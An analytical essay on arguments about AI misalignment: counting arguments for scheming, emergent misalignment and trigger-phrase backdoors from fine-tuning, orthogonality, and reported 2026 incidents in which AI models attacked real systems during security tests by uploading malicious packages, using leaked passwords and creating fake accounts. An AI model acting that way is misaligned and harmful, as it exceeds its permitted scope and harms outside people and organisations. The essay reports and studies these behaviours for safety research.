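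Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose correcting the goal as the robot works. Suppose health, freedom and friendship start at two, four and six units, so their product is 48. The owner tells the robot to count only health and friendship and to leave freedom alone. The robot divides the other eight units equally, which gives four of each good and the maximum product, 64. The goal was incomplete, but it did no harm because the robot left alone what the goal didn't mention. Under some further assumptions, they prove that repeating such steps leads to the best possible outcome. But it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things. The robot also has to let people change its goal, which a system that protects its goals would try to prevent.

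### Keys and chests

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward the right thing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys in a game. It learned to treat collecting keys as a goal, as well as opening chests, and when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Training could miss this. If a level has two keys and five chests, an agent that wants only open chests has to collect both keys, just like an agent that also likes keys for their own sake. The two agents behave identically and get the same reward. They would differ only in a level with, say, ten keys and two chests, where the first agent stops at two keys and the second keeps collecting.

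The designers saw keys only as an instrumental goal, but the agent came to treat them as a final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a simple example in which a reward function that confuses the two even slightly produces severe misalignment. It also describes how this confusion can arise when a system learns a reward function from people. A medical AI might similarly come to value promising trial results whether or not patients get better.

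Thorstad replies that the known examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to showing the kind of error that would cause a catastrophe. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems learn from more varied situations, as they do in people. That seems right for ordinary situations, but it is harder to predict what systems will do in situations that training can't include, such as having a real chance to take over the world.

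### GPT-4o on Russell's example

Russell's story also depends on a system that takes its instructions literally, and language models mostly don't. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused, and explained that it would be trying to end suffering and save lives without causing "unnecessary harm".

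GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Thorstad calls it "far from the best model". If anything, its age helps his case, because a superintelligence could surely identify what is wrong with Russell's plan if an old model can. Thorstad also cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

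The test is limited because Thorstad described the terrible plan himself, so the model only had to reject it. The situation was also imaginary, and the model had no laboratory and nothing to gain. Its answer shows that it knows people don't want tumors, but we learn less about what it would do if giving people tumors really were the best way to score well.

### What the pessimists originally claimed

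In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that the success of language models should make pessimists more hopeful. He says researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Soares, used to expect two separate difficulties. One was specifying human values, which means producing a usable function that rates how good any outcome is. The other was getting an AI to care about that function. Barnett thinks GPT-4 showed that specification is easier than they had expected, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer.

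His evidence includes a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps adding water until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

Yudkowsky rejects this account of his views. He says he always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the complexity of human values matters because all of that complexity has to get into the system's goals. Barnett replies that he never claimed anyone thought AI would fail to understand human values. His argument is about having a function that people can inspect and use, which is more than an AI's private understanding. A year later, he admitted that his careless wording had invited the misreading, but he stood by the argument.

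Barnett quotes a 2017 research agenda from the institute, and each side can find support in it. The agenda describes a system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects, when its makers wanted it to "cure cancer without doing anything bad". It supports Barnett by saying that writing out such intentions in full for a machine is implausible, if not impossible. But it also says that a system smart enough to work out the intended goal would still have to be built to pursue it, as Yudkowsky argues.

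Barnett seems right that specification has become easier, since nobody has to write out a list of human values when a model can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. But the model's judgment is still a proxy for those values. If a superintelligence searched for the outcome that the model rated highest, it might find one of the model's mistakes, as the railroad computer did. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, which is fair for everyday tasks but less clearly so for a system that searches through far more options than any person could.

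### Knowing and caring

An agent can know what people want without caring whether they get it, as a con artist does. The 2017 agenda makes a similar point about evolution. People can understand that natural selection favored sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction, but this gives them no reason to stop using contraceptives. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger applies the point to AI systems that learn from human writing. He thinks an AI can model people without having their values, just as someone can model clouds without being a cloud.

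Bensinger adds that training mostly shapes behavior, which is only a proxy for the motives we want. A system that cares about patients and one that cares about approval would both refuse a tester's request to give people tumors, so they would get the same reward. The two agents likewise behave the same way in a level where keys are scarce.

But pessimists can't use this distinction to avoid looking at evidence. Barnett stresses that GPT-4 carries out people's intentions as well as describing them. Repeatedly doing what people mean is some evidence of being motivated by their intentions. If no behavior could count as evidence of caring, we couldn't conclude that other people care about us either.

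Better evidence would come from situations in which different motives lead to different actions. Suppose we want to know whether the coffee robot cares about the cat. We learn little by asking it, or by watching it walk around the cat while its owner is in the kitchen. We learn more if it still avoids the cat when it believes nobody is watching and the longer route makes the coffee late. The evidence would be even stronger if it also protected a hamster that never appeared in its training, or told its owner about a mistake that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

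The same approach works for language models. We can give a model a task on which honest work scores worse than work that only looks good, and see which it does. The results are mixed, and Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes much of current models' behavior to something like the pursuit of apparent success. We could also look inside a model for whatever drives its choices, and check whether its behavior changes when we change how much approval it expects but keep people's interests the same.

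These tests become less reliable as systems become more capable. A system whose goal is approval will pass any test it recognizes, so a good result counts for less if the system may have guessed it was being tested. The most important situation to test is also the hardest to simulate, because the system would have to believe it could take control without being stopped.

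## Do trained AI systems end up with random goals?

A system that recognizes a test has reason to pass it, whatever its final goal, if passing helps it later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a system a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power afterwards. A schemer's good behavior is almost no evidence of its goal, so it may seem that we can only guess what a powerful AI would want, as if its goal were random.

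But nobody draws an AI system's goal at random. An AI model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random, so at first the network produces only noise. Developers then train it by gradient descent. They show the network examples, measure how far its output is from the output they want, and nudge every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a large model, they may do this more than a million times. How likely a goal is depends on what this training favors, and not only on how many possible goals there are.

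### Gold coins and paperclips

Suppose developers reward a system for the gold coins it collects in each training episode. Carlsmith points out that systems with several different goals would score well. The goal could be gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, such as round gold things, or the reward itself. A schemer would also score well, because it would collect coins for now so that its developers leave its goal alone. That goal could be to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.

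Systems that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to do well in training, but almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to do well. So there are many more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith has doubts about that last step. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, that ratio may hardly matter. Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy counting argument": so many goals would lead to scheming that we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits this is unprincipled. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use ordinary methods to train a system on varied, lengthy, real-world tasks, and the system is somewhat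 more capable than people, pursues goals coherently and understands its own training.

A formula makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Let *m* be the number of possible schemers that would do well in training and *n* the number of other systems that would. Let *v* be the average probability that training picks any particular schemer, and *w* the same for the others. The odds of getting a schemer are

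(*m* × *v*) / (*n* × *w*)

The strict counting argument shows that *m* is much larger than *n* but assumes that *v* and *w* are equal. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer to show how much depends on that assumption. If each step of training halves *v* relative to *w*, the two outcomes are equally likely after 100 steps, and a schemer is a million times less likely after 120. A large training run has far more than 120 steps.

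Training can only halve *v* if the systems perform differently, though. A perfect schemer collects exactly as many coins as a system that loves coins, so even a million steps wouldn't change the odds. Carlsmith hopes that real schemers will collect fewer, because they have to spend effort working out when to pretend and watching for chances to escape. Developers could increase this disadvantage by giving systems less time to think.

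### What counting predicts about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject even the hazy version. They argue that the same reasoning would also imply that neural networks can't learn arithmetic.

Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on only 992 pairs, so its answers to the other 99,999,008 had no effect on its training score. We would expect a function picked at random from all those that get the 992 training problems right to solve only about one new problem in 20,000, but actual networks do learn to solve new problems.

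The counting argument also implies that larger networks should do worse on new problems, because they can represent more functions and most functions are useless. In practice larger networks usually do better, even though bad networks are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others, and got accuracy below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training passed close to these bad networks but ended at 98.5% accuracy.

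Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument gives no reason to expect scheming, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Several people who replied to them said that they had counted the wrong things. Gradient descent adjusts parameters, and far more settings of the parameters produce a simple function such as addition than produce any particular table of arbitrary answers. If we count settings, counting no longer predicts that networks will fail. This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. Another participant asked what the counting still adds to the argument. We can be confident about an answer even when almost all the possible answers are wrong. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, for example, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, although almost every possible guess about the bias is wrong.

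The dispute is therefore about *v* and *w*, and the addition example gives us some evidence about them. Training favors regular patterns over arbitrary ones, but this may not count against schemers. A network that adds correctly on 992 problems and gives nonsense answers to the rest follows no pattern, whereas a schemer consistently does whatever serves its goal, in training and afterwards. Belrose and Pope answer that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to switch from obedience to rebellion at a subtle sign that it can get away with it.

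One of their critics thinks this argument applies only to weak systems, because any AI powerful enough to be dangerous can, by assumption, plan and deceive. The critic is right about ability, but the ability to deceive isn't enough to show that an AI will do so, just as a good trial lawyer's ability to deceive people isn't enough to show that the lawyer is a fraud.

An experiment with a simple video game gives the optimists more support. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. A vast number of strange goals would also have fitted those extra levels, but the agent learned none of them. However, it didn't know it was being trained, so it couldn't have schemed.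 The result is a good reason to reject the strict counting argument, but it doesn't justify a figure anywhere near as low as 0.1%.

### Why mice have legs

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares pessimists who count possible minds to creationists who count possible proteins. Creationists argue that evolution could never have found a useful protein because almost no random string of amino acids does anything useful. But evolution starts from proteins that already work. The proteins people use to see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, and it is much easier to get one from the other than to get either from nothing. AI developers likewise start from human data and their previous models. Gyges concludes that the number of possible minds can't by itself show that AI is doomed, but doesn't infer from this that AI is safe.

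Selection can make a rare property common. In a discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), the post's author asked readers to consider every DNA sequence that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse. Very few of these animals would have legs, and most would be little more than blobs of brain. Mice have legs because legs help an animal find food. The author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that selects against killing people as reliably as evolution selected for legs.

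A critic in that discussion defended counting but reached a surprisingly similar conclusion. The critic guessed that a superintelligent network with random parameters would have about a one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly. Starting from a model that had learned from human text would raise the chance to perhaps 20%, and further training would raise it to perhaps 50%. These are off-the-cuff numbers, but even for this defender of counting, the chance of a friendly system depends almost entirely on training.

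### Characters from text

Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pre-training. According to Amodei, the model learns a vast range of humanlike characters at this stage, because representing a nurse, a swindler or a bored teenager helps it predict what each will write next. In post-training, developers reward the answers they like. Amodei thinks this mostly selects one or more of the existing characters rather than building a new goal from scratch.

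If he is right, paperclips are a poor example, because hardly any character in human writing wants only paperclips. A great many characters care about other people at least a little, but plenty are villains, so we should still expect dangers, though different ones. Amodei suggests that a model could simply have a power-hungry personality, just as some people enjoy the idea of being evil masterminds more than anything they might achieve by it. Or it might read about ethics and decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. It might also conclude that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat everyone else.

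He therefore rejects the claim that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, while treating it as a real risk.

### Six thousand pieces of bad code

The best-known evidence that training selects among characters comes from an experiment with an unexpected result. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model about unrelated topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

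On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including recommending that humans be enslaved and giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the modified model's rate was about 6%.

A model trained on 6,000 pieces of secure code didn't change in this way, so training on code alone wasn't responsible. A model trained on the same insecure code didn't change either if the users in its training examples had asked for the code for a computer security class. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. It gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained the phrase, so someone testing it without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

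Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a model is a mixture of a helpful character, with a weight of 98%, and a malicious one, with 2%. The helpful character would slip a security hole into someone's program 10% of the time, by accident, and the malicious one 80% of the time. After three such examples, the weight of the malicious character is

(0.02 × 0.8³) / (0.02 × 0.8³ + 0.98 × 0.1³) ≈ 91%

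When the user asks for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it, so the examples don't distinguish between them and the malicious character stays at 2%. Gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation. The malicious character also never fully took over in the real models, which gave acceptable answers most of the time. But the calculation explains why the same code had such different effects in the two experiments. If models only learned to repeat what they had practiced, we would expect the same result in both.

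### Does good conduct spread too?

If training a model on a narrow set of bad behaviors makes it behave worse in general, training it on a narrow set of good behaviors might make it behave better in general. This would help developers a lot, because they can't train a model on every situation it will encounter.

Arithmetic partly supports the hope that training a model on good behavior makes it good in general. Suppose the malicious character starts with a weight of 2% and behaves well 80% of the time, while the helpful one behaves well 99% of the time. After 20 examples of good behavior, the malicious character's weight falls to about 0.03%. But if the malicious character is a schemer that behaves well in training as often as the helpful one, its weight stays at 2% however many examples there are. We can learn more about character from bad conduct than from good, because criminals often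 have a reason to act like decent people, while decent people seldom have a reason to act like criminals. Betley and colleagues' result, that training a model on bad behavior in one area can make it behave badly in others, therefore doesn't establish that the same holds for good behavior.

Some direct evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic's attempt to reduce biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with its task. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced this bias on one evaluation that the model had not been trained on. The result covers a single habit and was measured by the company that sells the model, so we can't infer from it that the model became more honest or kinder in general.

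Other evidence suggests that a model can have some virtues without others. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then, while running a business in a test, found reasons to take part in it. People do this too, but anyone who hopes that good traits come together has to explain why the model disapproved of price-fixing yet wasn't reluctant to do it.

### Will greater competence bring single-mindedness back?

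A model that mixes many half-consistent characters doesn't look much like an optimiser. Pessimists reply that this is temporary. They argue that a system can't spend months designing a drug if its aims keep changing, and that companies are training models on longer and longer tasks, where drifting or giving up lowers a model's score. Amodei partly agrees, saying that models become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable.

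Pessimists add that power helps with nearly all of the tasks models are trained on. A model that learns to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs might therefore learn to get power first, whatever the task. Amodei replies that developers can also train a model in how to do its work, so it doesn't have to infer its methods from its goals alone. An apprentice electrician, for example, learns not to leave live wires exposed as well as how to get the lights on.

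Belrose and Pope doubt that more searching makes a system more cunning. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation, has a second program estimate the chance that each would lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the planner considered vastly more plans, they expect it would find one whose risk the second program underestimates, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrator.

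This is a good argument against assuming that every search leads to a plot, though the patients in the example still don't get their operations. The second program also learned only from old lawsuits, so nothing in its training would lead it to rate blackmail highly. A model rewarded for finishing difficult tasks in the world does get more reward when a ruthless plan works. Carlsmith's 25% is likewise an estimate for systems that already pursue goals coherently, so someone who expects models to remain an incoherent collection of habits can give a much lower number without disagreeing with him about anything else.

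Becoming more coherent doesn't determine which goal a system pursues. A doctor who becomes more single-minded over a career may become more devoted to patients or to money. Greater competence makes a system with the wrong character more dangerous, but it doesn't turn a kind system into a paperclip maximizer.

### Attacks on real targets

By 2026 there was evidence from systems that could work for many hours without supervision. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had asked the models to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network and told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given them access.

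The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to get an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account at the main public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package, which fifteen systems installed. The model used a password leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

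The model sought money and email addresses only as a means to something else, so this is a small, real example of instrumental goals. It also kept writing that it was in a simulation, which is close to Amodei's worry about the video game. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later withdrew that reading. When its researchers replayed the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm and attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

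The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays containing hints that this was not the case. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realized that its targets were real, but it carried on in most replays.

Anthropic calls the behavior misaligned and reckless, but found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. If that is correct, these models did not have random goals. They pursued roughly what their testers had asked for and gave too little weight to anyone in the way, as the coffee robot did with the cat. They also don't look much like schemers, since a schemer waiting for its chance would be unlikely to draw attention to itself by publishing malicious software.

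### Saying that it would be harmful, and doing it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

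In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other companies' models.

The model could answer the moral question correctly, but its answer had little influence on what it did, which illustrates the difference between knowing what people want and caring about it. This doesn't show that the model cared only about the task. It may have had a real but weak reluctance that the task outweighed, or it may have reasoned its way around the reluctance, since it often gave bad arguments for thinking that its targets were simulated. But the case is a clear counterexample to the assumption that a model's moral opinions are reliable evidence of its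 motives.

In Anthropic's recreation of its own worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice that they are being tested. If training is the reason, developers have some control over how their models behave, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training produces more or less random goals.

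Newer models don't always behave better than older ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

A model that takes harmful action in 30% of simulated tests does not necessarily have a 30% chance of trying to seize power, and we have no way to convert one number into the other.

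### Safe because they are weak

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely as of July 2026. Two of its reasons are that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior would very probably have been detected, and that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk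 if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own account, so it is an informed judgment rather than an independent test of the models.

A superintelligence would by definition not have the limits that reassured METR, so we can't infer from the low risk in 2026 that the risk will stay low. Anthropic lists a related limitation of its own assessment, which is that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

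The incidents are an equally poor basis for predicting catastrophe. They happened in tests where the models were asked to carry out cyberattacks with the usual safeguards off, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The company also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. Most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to attack anything real, so the failure rate can't be taken as four in 481 million. But models disposed to harm people at every opportunity would probably have done so more often, unless they were hiding that disposition.

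Judging by the 2026 record, we should expect failures in which a model pursues an assigned task, understands that other people could get hurt, and finds a reason to continue. Nothing in that record suggests a model that wants paperclips or the exact opposite of human welfare. If a superintelligence had the same habit, Russell's story about the cancer cure would be more realistic than it looked when GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumors.

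## Does greater capability bring benevolent values or benevolent use?

One could hope that a superintelligence would outgrow the recklessness of the 2026 models. A machine that understood ethics better than any philosopher might see for itself why it shouldn't hurt anyone. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a similar unspoken assumption about AI, that better performance brings better morals.

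People who expect AI to cure diseases often rely on a different assumption, that whoever controls a capable system will use it well. Either assumption could be true without the other. A hospital could do a great deal of good with a system that had no values of its own, and a system with excellent values might do good even if its owner were a tyrant, as long as it could disobey.

### Any intelligence with any goal

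The first assumption conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom, who named the thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A person can use the same planning skill to reach a hospital quickly or to escape after a robbery. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

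The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, which supports the thesis. If he was right, a system that didn't already want to be good could learn every truth about ethics and act no differently. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves. A system might have other desires strong enough to outweigh those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without forming them. Its design might even be so alien that it has nothing we would recognize as a belief or a desire.

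*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that these arguments show only that a highly intelligent system with bad goals is possible, though people often take them to show more. They don't show that such a system is likely, let alone that a system's intelligence is no evidence about its goals. The orthogonality thesis would still be true if every superintelligence people ever built turned out to be kind.

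Bostrom's one claim about likelihood is that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That was reasonable in 2012, but it fits today's models badly because they pick up humanlike motives from text.

Optimists therefore don't have to refute the thesis. They need a reason to think that intelligence tends to push goals in a good direction.

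### Working out what a paperclip is

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) offers such a reason in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He argues that a superintelligence would have to work out what its own final goal means, and that doing so leads toward ethics. Even the goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, or whether a paperclip 20 nanometers long counts when it couldn't hold any paper. It also leaves open whether paperclips count if nobody could ever use them, because all the paper and all the people have been turned into more paperclips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the system would have to answer some itself.

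Petersen argues that a system can judge one version of a goal better than another by its coherence, or how well the system's goals and beliefs fit together. This is his reply to the objection that such a judgment is impossible, because any standard the system used would seem to be its real final goal. He thinks people reason this way too. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warm company over money, we think he has found a better goal, and not merely a different one.

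Coherence also has to hold over time. In an example Petersen borrows from the philosopher Sharon Street, a woman called Hortense doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. But she knows that she will care when the day comes, and will cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent planner avoids such conflicts by cooperating with its later selves.

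For software, no sharp line separates a later self from a copy or a successor. Petersen thinks there is also no sharp line between a system and its designers. A paperclip system got its goal from its designers, so to understand the goal it has to work out what they wanted, which was presumably paperclips that people could use. The designers' goals are connected to other people's goals in the same way. He thinks a system that tried to make all these goals fit together would more or less be doing ethics.

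The backward step is the weakest. A planner cooperates with its later self because that self will share its goal. This gives the planner no reason to adopt its maker's goals. Children often know exactly what their parents wanted for them and do something else. Training can also give a system a detailed goal without any reasoning by the system, as it did with the agent that learned to seek keys. Nor does coherence guarantee goodness. Petersen mentions a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

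Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. He says "we would still be in serious trouble" if a system with such a goal could become superintelligent.

His 30% is not the chance of a good system overall, because designers might succeed where automatic ethics fails. If they had an even chance of doing so in the remaining cases, the total would be

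0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%

### The soldier and the general

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) claims that the usual argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the first premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, the word means general intelligence, like a human's but greater. In the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without questioning the goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

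Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what matters as the battle changes and may give up one battle to win the war. A program with only the soldier's kind of intelligence can play superb chess, but it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that a power cut could stop it from winning and that people control the power. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can reason this broadly would never consider whether some things matter more than winning at chess.

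The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligence could consider changing its goal, but would have only its current goal by which to judge the change. Suppose a system whose goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Similarly, Dung argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to become a person who might join the other side.

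There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip system. The stronger AI threatens to smash the system and every paperclip it comes across, but offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the system adopts its goal. The paperclip system agrees because there will be more paperclips than if it refuses.

This reply is convincing for a system with one definite final goal, but less so for a system without one. Häggström says that people often lack such a goal, and he thinks we keep revising our goals partly because we don't know what our final goals are, or whether we have any. Today's models, with their mixture of half-consistent motives, seem closer to people than to the paperclip system. So Müller and Cannon may well be right that a general intelligence would revise its goals, but their argument doesn't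 show in which direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), for instance, predicts that competition will favor systems that pursue intelligence itself, rather than human morality or paperclips.

### If there are moral facts

Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, could give a reason to expect greater capability to bring benevolent values. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a system able to work out difficult mathematics, which like morality isn't about physical objects, could also work out that suffering is bad and paperclips don't matter. It also argues that a fully rational system would then act on those conclusions.

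Häggström replies that realism is not enough. The system must also be able to discover the moral truth, and the discovery must compel it to act. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* puts the first at 85%. Suppose, for illustration, that if there are moral truths, there is a 70% chance that any superintelligence would find them, and that if it did, there is a 50% chance that it would have to obey them. The chance that all three conditions hold is then

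0.85 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 30%

The last condition is probably the hardest to defend, since people seem able to know what is right without caring about it. Defenders can say that people who know better and still do wrong suffer from weakness of will, which a perfectly rational mind wouldn't have. Bostrom replies that even if anyone who fully grasps a moral truth must act on it, a system might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires and still be superb at planning.

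A system that obeyed the true morality might not be good for us either. Häggström cites a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which pleasure is the only thing that matters and a perfectly moral machine therefore has strong reason to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe goes to pleasure. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* accepts the harsher conclusion that if killing us were objectively good, we should be killed. This is consistent, but it means that a superintelligence could act morally without bringing the benefits people hope for, such as a cure for cancer.

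### A pretty large angle

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he worked on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the "practically-relevant version" of orthogonality and proposes a Pretty Large Angle Thesis instead. He accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness and that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but he denies that this would happen easily. He compares it to the few people with an IQ of 180 who care mostly about heroin, and he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much.

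Aaronson's main evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening human sympathy and helping to end slavery. He also calls the Second World War a giant test of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that the more moral side won partly because it attracted more of the best scientists. But one war whose outcome had many causes is weak evidence for a general law, and Aaronson admits that the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who worked for Germany, doesn't fit the pattern.

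The argument from education is better, though it may depend on what the pupil already cares about. A reader who replied to *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* gave the example of a child who learns that stealing makes the victim suffer. Most children would then be less willing to steal because they already dislike hurting people, but a psychopath could learn the same fact and not change.

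Training on human writing might give a model the concern for others that education needs to build on. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that orthogonality doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge and need these values to tell what is relevant to a question. It also predicts that they will have no urge to survive or dominate, since their goals come from their users. The argument about values is a good reason to expect language models to be more humanlike than a paperclip maximizer. The lack of a drive to survive or dominate is less reassuring after the 2026 incidents, in which models attacked real targets while pursuing goals that their testers had given them.

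Humanlike values also include cruelty. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* notes that a system that maximizes paperclip production would have no reason to torture anyone, whereas a more humanlike one might. It compares two hypothetical minds. One, chosen at random, has a 99% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of helping people prosper. The other, trained on human writing, has a 90% chance of supporting survival, a 9% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of making people suffer. The essay leaves open which is preferable, although the second is far better if we care only about survival.

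Aaronson gives about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity. The two probabilities are close to equal, but they aren't 50% each. If both are 2%, the remaining 96% covers futures in which AI does neither.

### The loner and the dictator

If developers solve all of these problems and build a system that reliably does what its user wants, the second assumption matters most, because the outcome depends on the user. Amodei distinguishes two dangers here, misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power.

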